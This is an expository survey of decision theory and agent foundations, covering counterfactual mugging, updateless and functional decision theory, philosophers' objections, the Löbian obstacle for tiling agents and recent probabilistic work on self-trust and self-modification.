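With a Low card, Alice has to give up 25 cents for the sake of the 75 cents she would have saved with a High one. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a starker version of this choice. Omega, an imaginary being that is honest and predicts people perfectly, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for \$100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you \$10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

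$$0.5 \times (-\$100) + 0.5 \times \$10{,}000 = \$4{,}950,$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Omega doesn't have to be perfect. If its predictions are right with probability $r$, paying is the better policy whenever $r$ is above 50.5%.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay by stipulating that you will never meet Omega again and that paying changes nothing else in the real world. You also could not have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit \$1,000 if you refused, because you first hear of the offer after the coin has landed.

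Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay, although agents who follow them would have wanted to commit to paying. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that an evidential agent would commit at any time before learning how the coin landed, but a causal agent would commit only before Omega scans it to make the prediction, because a later commitment can't affect the scan. Either agent might pay after the toss if it thought it could be a simulation run by Omega.

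In one variant of the problem, the payer gains money rather than giving it away for the sake of someone who doesn't exist. Omega asks for \$100 however the coin lands, and then pays \$10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid on the other result. Anyone who would pay on both results ends up \$9,900 richer. An agent that refuses because it ignores what it would have done on the other result misses out on this gain every time.

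A reader of Nesov's post imagined an opposite being, No-mega, which gives \$10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then a mistake if No-mega is more than about half as likely to turn up as Omega. An updateless agent facing Omega knows which being turned up, but still uses the odds from before the meeting. Another reader asked why anyone should prefer old probabilities to new ones. On the updateless view, the new ones leave out a situation in which the agent's policy still matters.

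### Choosing a policy

A policy $\pi$ assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule as a maximization, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_E M(\pi, E)\, U(E).$$

Here $E$ is a possible history of everything the agent cares about, and $U(E)$ is its value. $M(\pi, E)$ is the probability, judged before any observation, that $E$ would happen if the agent followed $\pi$. When the agent observes $x$, it does $\pi^*(x)$ without updating these probabilities on $x$.

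Alice has two possible observations and two acts, so she has four policies. She can always show her card, show it only if it is High, show it only if it is Low, or never show it. The first three let Bob work out the card and cost Alice 50 cents on average. The last costs her 25 cents, so an updateless Alice hides a Low card even after seeing it.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and after the draw it receives a logarithmic score. The best policy is to state the fraction of remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian would make the same forecasts, and the two agents differ only where the payoff depends on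 what the agent would have done after seeing something else.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory came first. Its agent treats its choice as the output of an abstract computation and asks what would follow from each possible output. An exact copy runs the same computation, and a good predictor has worked out its result, so the agent reasons as if it were choosing for them too. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma. But it updates on what it sees before choosing, so it has no obvious reason to pay Omega. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls the theory's answer apparently undefined.

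Dai wrote his proposal because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish the details soon. His agent is a program $S$ that has preferences about how certain other programs run. These programs represent ways the world might be, and some of them call $S$. Given an input, the agent considers each output it might return and works out how the world-programs would run as a result. In his program for counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with \$100, and Omega asks for it if a coin lands heads. An agent that pays ends up with \$0 on heads and \$10,100 on tails, an average of \$5,050, while one that refuses has \$100 either way.

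Dai's main change was to leave out updating. After seeing heads, his agent doesn't set the probability of the tails program to zero. It can ignore any program that its output for this input can't affect, and in ordinary cases this gives the same result as updating. But the tails program contains a prediction of that output, so the agent has to consider that program.

This first version, now called UDT 1.0, chose an output only for the input it had received, and could fail to coordinate with itself. In LessWrong's example, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between \$10 and \$20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it that sees the other side of the coin chooses differently. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses \$10 if it thinks the simulation is more than two thirds likely to do the same. In 2010 Dai proposed UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies, as in the formula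 above. The policy of choosing \$20 on both sides earns the most, so UDT 1.1 always chooses \$20.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein considered two ideas from this work the most promising: choosing policies, and reasoning about what would follow if a computation had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares built functional decision theory on both in 2017.

| Theory | What the agent supposes it can vary | Does it update first? |
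|---|---|---|
| Causal | Its physical act | Yes |
| Timeless | The output of its computation | Yes |
| UDT 1.0 | Its output for the present input | No |
| UDT 1.1 | Its whole policy | No |
| Functional | The output of its decision function, or its whole policy in the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer | No |

Functional decision theory still differs from Dai's updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares adapt causal theorists' diagrams by adding the decision function to them. Soares, as quoted on LessWrong, says Dai is holding out for something closer to evidential decision theory, in which the agent conditions on its policy while uncertain about logic. Neither side has a full account of how to do this.

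### Objections from philosophers

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he was unconvinced. In one of his cases, a man has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer demands \$1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not perfect, and the man knows he will never be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory tells him to refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

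The advice to refuse holds only if the blackmailer predicts very accurately. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing \$1,000,000 and the blackmailer's prediction of what a person would do is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. If he approaches only those he expects to pay, a policy of refusing loses $1{,}000{,}000\varepsilon$ dollars on average and a policy of paying loses $1 - \varepsilon$ dollars. Refusing is better only if he is wrong less than about once in a million times. If he is right 99% of the time, the man should pay under functional decision theory too.

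The extreme cases remain, such as one in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), where a person must take one of two boxes. The left box visibly contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it, and the right box is safe but costs \$100. The bomb is there because a long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion times, expected her to take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, since a person with that policy saves \$100 and almost never finds a bomb.

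Defenders reply that people who follow the theory do better overall. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Those who would refuse do better only if one also counts how rarely they are blackmailed. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but he doesn't think it determines which act is rational.

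One commenter argued that a perfect blackmailer could never blackmail someone who would refuse, so that case couldn't count against the theory. Schwarz replied that he meant predictors who can be wrong. Another defender suggested that the man can't tell whether he is the real person or the blackmailer's prediction of him, and that refusing probably makes him the prediction. Schwarz said he was sure he was real and nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

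In Schwarz's strangest case, a man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none, so the theory recommends that he have children. A man who followed causal decision theory would have none and be happier. In this case, functional decision theory includes the effects of its recommendation on everyone who follows it, including people who chose long ago.

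Schwarz also offers another explanation for why refusing blackmail can seem sensible. A causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, and one who cares about her twin will cooperate with the twin. On this view, evolution could have produced such behaviour by changing what people care about instead of how they decide. This explains a good deal about people, but it doesn't help an agent whose goals are fixed, such as Alice, who cares only about money.

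His technical objection is harder to answer. The agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If the agent did the same, it could conclude anything about the acts it won't take, which is how the proof-based agent came to take the \$5. Schwarz suggests supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is false but not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say the main open question is how to reason from mathematically impossible suppositions.

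Some of the dispute may be about what a decision theory is for. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes Paul Christiano's view that much of it is a semantic disagreement over words like "right", and recasts the theory as an account of commitments. Schwarz's distinction between the engineer's question and the agent's fits this reading. An agent that can rewrite itself faces both questions, because it is its own engineer. If it followed causal decision theory, it would want to replace that rule, at least for predictions that nobody has made yet.

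### Would an updateless agent change itself?

An updateless agent seems to have no such reason. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski sets out the argument for this, which he thinks most people who worked on the theory believed at some point. The agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior. Any new rule it might adopt would also produce some policy, which could be no better by the same prior, so the agent would gain nothing by changing. Since the prior never changes, this remains true whatever the agent observes. For example, Alice ranks her four policies in the same order before and after she sees her card.

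The argument assumes that payoffs depend only on what the agent would do. Schwarz imagines someone who punishes anyone using functional decision theory. An agent that expected to meet such a person would have a reason to stop using the theory. Defenders reply that one can invent a similar punishment for any theory. This is a fair defense against rival theories, but it implies that no theory is reflectively consistent in every possible world.

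Demski calls the argument naive and gives three objections. The first is that the argument confuses what the agent will do with what the agent expects to do. Suppose the agent will face a puzzle tomorrow that pays \$10 for the right answer. It will solve the puzzle, but today it gives itself only a 60% chance. If someone offers it \$7 today to give up the attempt, it should accept, because it expects only \$6 from trying. It has then bound itself to a worse policy because it couldn't predict how well it would reason.

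The second objection is to the word "best", because the policy that is best on average over the prior may not be the one the agent thinks is best. Suppose a policy pays \$10 if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and the number is prime. It is prime in every world in the prior, so the policy's average payoff is \$10. An agent that hasn't calculated this by running every world to the end might give the number a 10% chance of being prime and value the policy at \$1.

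The third is that an agent can gain information just by thinking, as with the factoring program. An agent about to bet on the number after a second's thought would rather be one that first tests whether the number is prime. After the test, that agent might follow a completely different policy.

These objections do not apply to a logically omniscient agent, which would know its own future acts, know the true averages, and learn nothing by thinking, so the argument is much stronger for an idealized agent than for an embedded one.

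### What the earlier self doesn't know

Comparing whole policies also takes far more computation than comparing acts. With $m$ acts and $n$ possible observations, there are $m^n$ policies. An agent with ten on-off sensors has 1,024 possible observations, so even with only two acts it has $2^{1024}$ policies, a number with 309 digits. In many ordinary problems, an agent can avoid this by finding the best act for each observation separately. If a predictor is involved, the payoff after one observation may depend on the act the agent would choose after another, so this shortcut can fail, as it did for UDT 1.0.

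Demski and Garrabrant point out a limit that more computing power wouldn't remove. The earlier self can choose well only if it can foresee every possible situation. It could do this with a prior that already contained every possibility, but an embedded agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along. If it meets something its earlier self never imagined, the question of what that self would have wanted may have no answer.

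It is also unclear how to be updateless about logic. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. It asks for \$100 if the digit is odd, and pays \$10,000 if the digit is even and Omega predicts that you would have paid on odd. Before anyone calculates the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of \$4,950, as with the coin. An agent that calculates the digit and finds it odd knows that the even case was never possible, but it will still pay if it rates policies by its probabilities from before the calculation.

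But the agent has to calculate to find a good policy, so it can't go back to a state in which it had calculated nothing. If the agent is a logical inductor, it could choose its policy using the prices from some early day. If the day is too early, the prices are close to nonsense, and if it is too late, they already reflect the digit. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem logical updatelessness and list it as open.

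Two updateless agents can also harm each other. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other. A driver that swerves gets nothing. If only one swerves, the other wins \$10, and if neither swerves, each loses \$50. Each driver's prior gives a 90% chance that the other will swerve for an opponent who is committed to going straight. Committing is then worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ dollars, so both commit and crash. Either could have avoided this by finding out what the other would do before choosing. But a driver known to do this gives the other an incentive to commit, so each has a reason to decide before it learns anything.

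Martín Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, agrees that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximize expected value under a fixed prior. But he thinks such agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because some would be trapped by bad priors and others would fail to coordinate. An updateless agent can choose a policy of learning, as it does with the urn, but only if its prior implies that learning is worthwhile, and the drivers' priors imply the opposite.

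Soto also doubts that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to avoid such outcomes, as Yudkowsky expects. Greater intelligence would help the drivers if they used it to learn about each other before committing, but their priors give them a reason to avoid learning this. Both are reflectively consistent, and each would still endorse the policy that caused the crash after it happened.

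## How an agent can trust its successor

Each of the two drivers committed a later self to a single act, whereas people planning an ordinary journey leave many decisions to their later selves. Suppose Ana plans to drive from Leeds to Bristol on Friday. She chooses the motorways and exits in advance, but not when to brake or change lanes, because she doesn't yet know where the other cars will be. She leaves those choices to her later self, who will see the road and will still want to reach Bristol. If she could predict every turn of the wheel, she could check each one beforehand and wouldn't need to trust her later self.

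Vingean reflection is justified trust of this kind in a successor that knows more or thinks better than the agent does now. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that a writer can't work out exactly what a much cleverer character would do. Similarly, a chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can be confident that the grandmaster will beat her. The successor may be a new machine or the same agent a week later. Either way, it hasn't made its decisions yet, so the agent can judge them only by how the successor will make them.

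### Trusting one's later beliefs

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for the simplest case, in which a person considers only what she will later believe. His reflection principle is

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r\big) = r.$$

If Ana supposes that on Friday morning she will think rain 70% likely, then on that supposition she should already think it 70% likely. Her present belief should therefore equal the average of the beliefs she might later hold, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks Friday's forecast is equally likely to leave her 70% or 30% confident of rain, she should be 50% confident now.

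Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person accepts as fair but that together are sure to lose her money. Suppose Ana is going to a party. She thinks there is a 50% chance that at midnight she will be 90% sure she is fit to drive. She also thinks that if she does feel that sure, the chance that she is fit will be only 50%, because she will have been drinking. Before the party, a bookmaker buys a ticket from her for \$5 that pays \$10 if she is fit to drive at midnight, and they agree to cancel the sale unless she is then 90% sure. He also bets her \$2 at even odds that she won't be that sure. If she is, he sells the ticket back to her for \$9, making \$4 whether or not she is fit, and loses the \$2 bet. If she isn't, the sale is cancelled and he wins the \$2 bet. He ends up \$2 ahead in either case.

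Ana can protect herself by trusting her midnight confidence now, but that would obviously be a mistake. David Christensen pointed out in 1991 that a bookmaker can profit in the same way from a couple who share a bank account and disagree about something, and nobody concludes that one of them must be irrational. In both cases the bookmaker exploits a difference between two sets of beliefs, so the loss doesn't show that Ana's earlier beliefs are at fault.

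Drink and drugs are the best-known counterexamples, but the principle can also fail for a sober person. In William Talbott's example, also from 1991, Ana knows that she had spaghetti tonight. In a year she will have forgotten, and will think it about 10% likely because she has spaghetti one night in ten. Knowing this gives her no reason to doubt now what she ate. In a case from Arntzenius, a traveller goes to Shangri-La over the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by sea if it lands tails. Anyone who comes by sea has those memories replaced on arrival with false memories of the mountains. A traveller in the mountains is certain that the coin landed heads. On arrival she will remember the mountains, but she would remember them in either case, so her confidence in heads should drop to one half, even though she has forgotten nothing and made no mistake. She can foresee this drop while she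 is in the mountains, but she should still be certain of heads there.

The principle holds for someone who is certain that she will keep her memories and will change her beliefs only by conditioning on true evidence. Ana comes close to this ideal as the driver but not at the party. An embedded agent can't assume the principle holds, because its environment might damage or rewrite the machinery that forms its beliefs. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors gives an approximate version of the principle, but only for an inductor that keeps running as designed.

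### The Löbian obstacle

An agent also has to trust what its successor will do. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked when an agent would approve a successor built on the same design, which would approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Their agent has a goal $G$ and a formal theory $T$, such as Peano Arithmetic. In a slightly simplified version, it takes an action only if it proves in $T$ that the action achieves $G$. One of its possible actions is to build a successor that follows the same rule.

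1. The agent can read the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves "if $b$, then $G$". In symbols, if the successor does $b$, then $\Box(b \to G)$.
2. To approve the successor, the agent needs to prove something stronger, that if the successor does $b$, then $G$ really follows.
3. The missing step is $\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$, and the agent needs it for every action the successor might take.
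4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this for a given $b$ only if it already proves $b \to G$.

The agent could prove in advance that each possible action achieves $G$, but then it would be doing all its successor's thinking, leaving little reason to build one. It can't accept the missing step as a general principle either, because $T$ would then prove that every action achieves $G$, even destructive ones.

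The test becomes useless if it is relaxed to call an action acceptable when the action achieves $G$ or when $T$ proves that it is acceptable. The relaxed test would let the agent accept its successor's proofs without having to conclude that they are true. But under this definition, $T$ can prove that any provably acceptable action is acceptable, which is the premise of Löb's theorem. So $T$ proves that every action is acceptable, and the agent will accept any action.

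### A chain of weaker theories

A theory can prove that a weaker one is sound, so an agent can safely build a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let $\text{PA}_0$ be Peano Arithmetic, and let each $\text{PA}_{n+1}$ be $\text{PA}_n$ plus the principle that everything $\text{PA}_n$ proves is true. An agent using $\text{PA}_3$ can approve a successor that uses $\text{PA}_2$, which can approve one that uses $\text{PA}_1$, which can approve one that uses $\text{PA}_0$. The agent using $\text{PA}_0$ can't approve any successor of this kind.

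A larger starting number only postpones the end. Logicians can continue the sequence past all the finite numbers, but an agent at the first infinite stage has to give its successor some particular finite $n$, and the numbers then decrease as before. Every descending sequence of such stages is finite, however high the agent starts.

Each generation is also worse at mathematics. A Goodstein sequence can grow enormously at first, but it always reaches zero. Peano Arithmetic can prove this for any particular starting number, but it can't prove the general statement that it holds for every starting number. $\text{PA}_1$ can, so when an agent that uses $\text{PA}_1$ builds a successor on $\text{PA}_0$, the successor can't prove a theorem that the agent could.

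### Two technical solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two ways to stop the decline. The first reverses the sequence, so that $T_0$ has an axiom that the proofs of $T_1$ are correct, $T_1$ has the same axiom about $T_2$, and so on. No theory has such an axiom about itself. But all the theories are defined in the same way, so $T_0$ can prove that any proof in $T_0$ becomes a proof in $T_1$ when every index goes up by one. $T_0$ can therefore prove that its own proofs are correct, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

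The repair attaches a condition to each axiom. The axiom in $T_n$ is now that the proofs of $T_{n+1}$ are correct *if the number $n$ does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory*. For any particular $n$, the theory can check the condition by calculation. But it can't prove the condition for all $n$, because that would prove set theory consistent, which Peano Arithmetic can't do. The argument about raising every index therefore fails. Every theory in the sequence can trust the next, and none is weaker than Peano Arithmetic.

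The drawback is that $T_0$ proves something false. It can still prove that if the condition held for every $n$, then $T_0$ would be inconsistent. From this it derives that the condition fails for some $n$, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

The second solution is Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*. It adds a symbol $\kappa$ to the theory, which stands for an unspecified whole number. The new axiom is that if $\kappa$ is above 0 and the theory proves a sentence, then that sentence is true with $\kappa - 1$ in place of $\kappa$. So if $\kappa$ is above 0 and a successor proves that its action is safe for $\kappa$ steps, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps.

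This is consistent whatever number $\kappa$ stands for. If $\kappa$ is 0, the axiom makes no claim. If all the axioms are true when $\kappa$ is 6, then everything the theory proves is true when $\kappa$ is 6, which is what the new axiom requires when $\kappa$ is 7. The same step leads to 8 and to any larger number. A comment on the forum post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the trust does not run out after $\kappa$ generations. The agents never learn anything about $\kappa$, so no agent ever finds itself at the end of the chain, and each can approve a successor with exactly the same theory.

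Both constructions show that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out an endless line of equally strong agents, but neither plausibly describes how a sensible agent would think. The first agent is wrong about set theory, and the second makes all its plans depend on a number that doesn't correspond to anything in its world.

### Why the goal is a threshold

These agents can only aim for a yes-or-no goal, such as earning at least \$5. In the five-and-ten problem, either bill would satisfy that goal. According to the same comment, researchers first proved tiling for such satisficers and then for "meliorizers", which act when they can prove that an action improves on some fallback plan. The comment calls maximizing "untenable".

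If a successor acts only on proofs that its action is good enough, and its proofs are correct, then whatever it does will be good enough. A parent that only needs a good enough outcome therefore doesn't have to know which action the successor will take. But a maximizing parent has to prove that no other action would be better than building this successor. Some of the alternatives are to build different successors, and since the parent can't predict in detail what they would do, it can't easily put an upper limit on how well they would do. Suppose the successor takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff. To predict that it will take a given action, the parent has to show that it won't prove a higher payoff for another. That requires assuming that the theory is consistent, as PrudentBot had to when it tested its opponent against DefectBot.

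Meliorizers are closer to what we want, but their behavior depends heavily on the fallback plan. An agent whose fallback is to do nothing may accept a very small improvement.

### The agent that puts it off forever

An endless chain of trust can go wrong in another way. In one example, there is one agent for each day, forever, and any of them can press a button. Each agent gets a reward of 1 if it or a later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Every agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

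Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have proved that a later agent will. Since today's agent trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button after today, so it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

Each agent's confidence depends on the next agent's proof, and none of these proofs depends on an agent actually pressing the button. A deadline would solve this problem because the agent on the last day couldn't prove that a later agent would press the button, so it would press it itself. The earlier agents would then have been right to leave it alone.

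In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a general theorem behind the story, by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series of extensions of Peano Arithmetic proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. This means that their theorems can all be true together only if there are extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. The agents prove that someone will press the button on some numbered day, which can be true only if that day comes after every ordinary day.

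The theorem covers the first of the two technical solutions and explains its agent's odd belief about set theory. $T_0$ proves that set theory contains a contradiction, but that contradiction would need a code larger than every ordinary number. Parametric polymorphism avoids the theorem because its agents trust their successors only if $\kappa > 0$.

The paradox also arises without formal proof. The forum post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* restates it for causal decision theorists who consult an oracle. Let program $B_i$ output 1 if agent $i$ presses the button, and otherwise repeat the oracle's answer about whether $B_{i+1}$ outputs 1. Each agent leaves the button alone if the oracle answers that $B_{i+1}$ may output 1. If the oracle always answers yes, no agent presses the button, but every program outputs 1, so all the oracle's answers are correct by the rules for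 reflective oracles.

### From proofs to probabilities

In 2013 Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove a positive tiling result. Demski now seems to prefer the probabilistic approach. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he invited others to help him find new tiling theorems, and a reply to a reader there, apparently his own, says he has "lost interest in the Löbian approach". According to the reply, probabilistic results can be strong enough and need less suspicious-looking tricks, and expected value describes an agent better than a proof of safety for every action does.

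Reflective oracles let probabilistic agents have beliefs about themselves, but Demski objects that they make trust too easy by allowing a sort of "prophecy", in which an agent could approve its successor by foreseeing everything the successor will do. Ana would be in the same position if she could see each turn of the wheel before she left Leeds. A tiling theorem for agents with oracles would therefore not explain Vingean reflection.

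### *Understanding Trust*

The most developed probabilistic results are in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). It defines trust relative to a list of possible modifications: one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to make any of those modifications to the other. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. The definition of trust also applies to a person judging a machine, or a machine judging the people who may want to shut it down, but the theorems concern a single agent and its own later decisions.

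All the theorems are about updateless agents, which by design have the least reason to regret their own rules. The first formalises the argument that UDT 1.1 has nothing to gain by changing its rule, and it also assumes fairness, meaning that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. A robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have. Pretending is worth just as much, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent doesn't trust anyone, having already fixed every future response in one enormous calculation.

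UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately, leaves something to trust. Suppose that on Monday Ana can fit a device to her car that will force it to take the coast road on Friday. Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.0 agent won't strictly prefer such a device under five assumptions:

- *Fine-grained fairness.* Fitting the device is worth exactly as much as pretending to fit it on Monday and then taking the coast road on Friday by choice.
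- *Limited self-modification.* The device fixes one response to one observation, and it can't force any further self-modification.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* Ana is certain that on Friday she will take whichever road her decision rule rates highest, though she needn't know which road that is.
- *Action coordination.* She is certain that the road her rule rates highest on its own also belongs to the best combination of acts for Monday and Friday.
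- *Faith in joint argmax.* She expects at least as much from "whichever road belongs to the best combination" as from the best combination she can name.

The proof compares having the device with not having it. Fairness implies that the device is worth as much as some combination of ordinary acts, and so no more than the best combination. By the last assumption, Ana expects at least as much if she leaves Friday's part of the best combination unspecified as if she specifies it. Action coordination and her knowledge of her own rule imply that this is what she will do on Friday anyway, so the device gains her nothing. Her trust is Vingean because she trusts a choice without knowing what it will be.

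An earlier theorem in the paper reaches the same conclusion from fairness and the assumption that the agent rates each act of any better policy at least as highly as its own. Demski and colleagues reject this as an explanation of trust because it comes close to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

Demski and colleagues also acknowledge the weak point of the stronger theorem. Suppose the coast road is worth 10 to Ana and the inland road 8, but she hasn't finished comparing them and is only 70% sure that her calculation on Friday will favour the coast. She then expects $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 8 = 9.4$ from leaving the choice until Friday and 10 from the device, so she fits the device. The assumption of faith in joint argmax rules this case out by requiring her to expect the full 10 from leaving the choice until Friday. They compare this to knowing how good your next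 chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

The limit on self-modification is also severe. They think it could be much weaker for agents that learn, but that it would not disappear, because an agent can't observe in any finite time how a permanent change to itself turns out. They present all the results as mathematical sketches.

### Trust between earlier and later selves

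An updateless agent needs trust in both directions, because its later self has to follow plans based on its earlier self's beliefs, however poor those beliefs were. Demski and colleagues would like an updateless logical inductor to behave as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous, and they illustrate this with a new version of counterfactual mugging. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. Omega then tosses the coin and asks the agent for \$10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent \$100, provided the agent would have paid on heads.

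If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, the best policy is to estimate the probability of heads from them and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the tosses don't matter and the agent should always pay. So the best policy uses a piece of evidence exactly when Omega's prediction does. Nobody has yet shown how to get this behaviour from an agent that learns by calculating, partly because it isn't clear what should count as an observation when the agent has only been thinking.

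Sam Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian logical induction* suggests an answer, which is to treat the inductor's own new prices as the observation. Let $P_{n-1}$ be its beliefs on one day and $Q$ a possible list of prices for the next. His constraints imply

$$P_{n-1}(\varphi) = \sum_Q P_{n-1}(\text{“tomorrow's prices are } Q\text{”})\; Q[\varphi],$$

where $Q[\varphi]$ is the price of $\varphi$ on that list. This is van Fraassen's principle that present belief equals expected future belief, now as an exact rule for a limited reasoner. However, an inductor can satisfy it trivially by being certain that its prices won't change. Every change would then be an event to which it gave probability zero. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal still lacks some requirement of rationality.

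### Work since 2025

In 2024, Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. In the spring of 2025, he ran a project on it with four junior researchers, including his two co-authors. His next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain and lets any action have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This suits an embedded agent better, since a fall or a power cut can also change its thinking. In January 2026, he described the paper as an incremental improvement.

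A more ambitious attempt, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, appeared by June 2026. It describes the 2025 theorem as relying on a coherent prior and logical omniscience. The theorem's five assumptions don't name either one, but an agent that always knows the value of its best choice before finding it is nearly omniscient. The document names no author and mentions no outside review, so its theorems are best treated as unverified.

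The document first allows the agent to be wrong by up to a fixed amount. If Ana undervalues her Friday choice by at most 0.6, she prefers the device by at most 0.6, because the rest of the proof doesn't magnify the error. The document then puts the agent in a repeated version of the problem and applies the theory of bounded inductive rationality, which requires an agent to test hypotheses that predict a higher reward than it expects. As the agent learns what each combination of acts is worth, its average error shrinks to zero, and so does its average preference for modifying itself.

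This version places two conditions on the decision problem. Roughly, what the agent does in one situation must not be evidence about what it does in the other, and one of its acts must be best whatever happens in the other situation. Problems with predictors and copies, which updateless decision theory was meant for, often break the first condition. In the document's alternative, the agent commits to trying every combination of acts infinitely often, but more and more rarely, so the loss from exploring becomes negligible. By fairness, a self-modification is worth the same as a combination of ordinary acts, so the agent can learn the modification's value without modifying itself.

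If the proofs are right, an agent can learn to trust itself from experience instead of having to be omniscient, which is closer to how people come to trust themselves. But the agent has to face the same choice repeatedly, with rewards whose averages stay fixed, and it must survive every experiment. The guarantee also applies only on average. An agent that strongly preferred to rewrite itself on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would still satisfy it, because those rounds' share of the total shrinks toward zero. That may be good enough for decisions that can be reversed, but it doesn't rule out a single, permanent self-modification.
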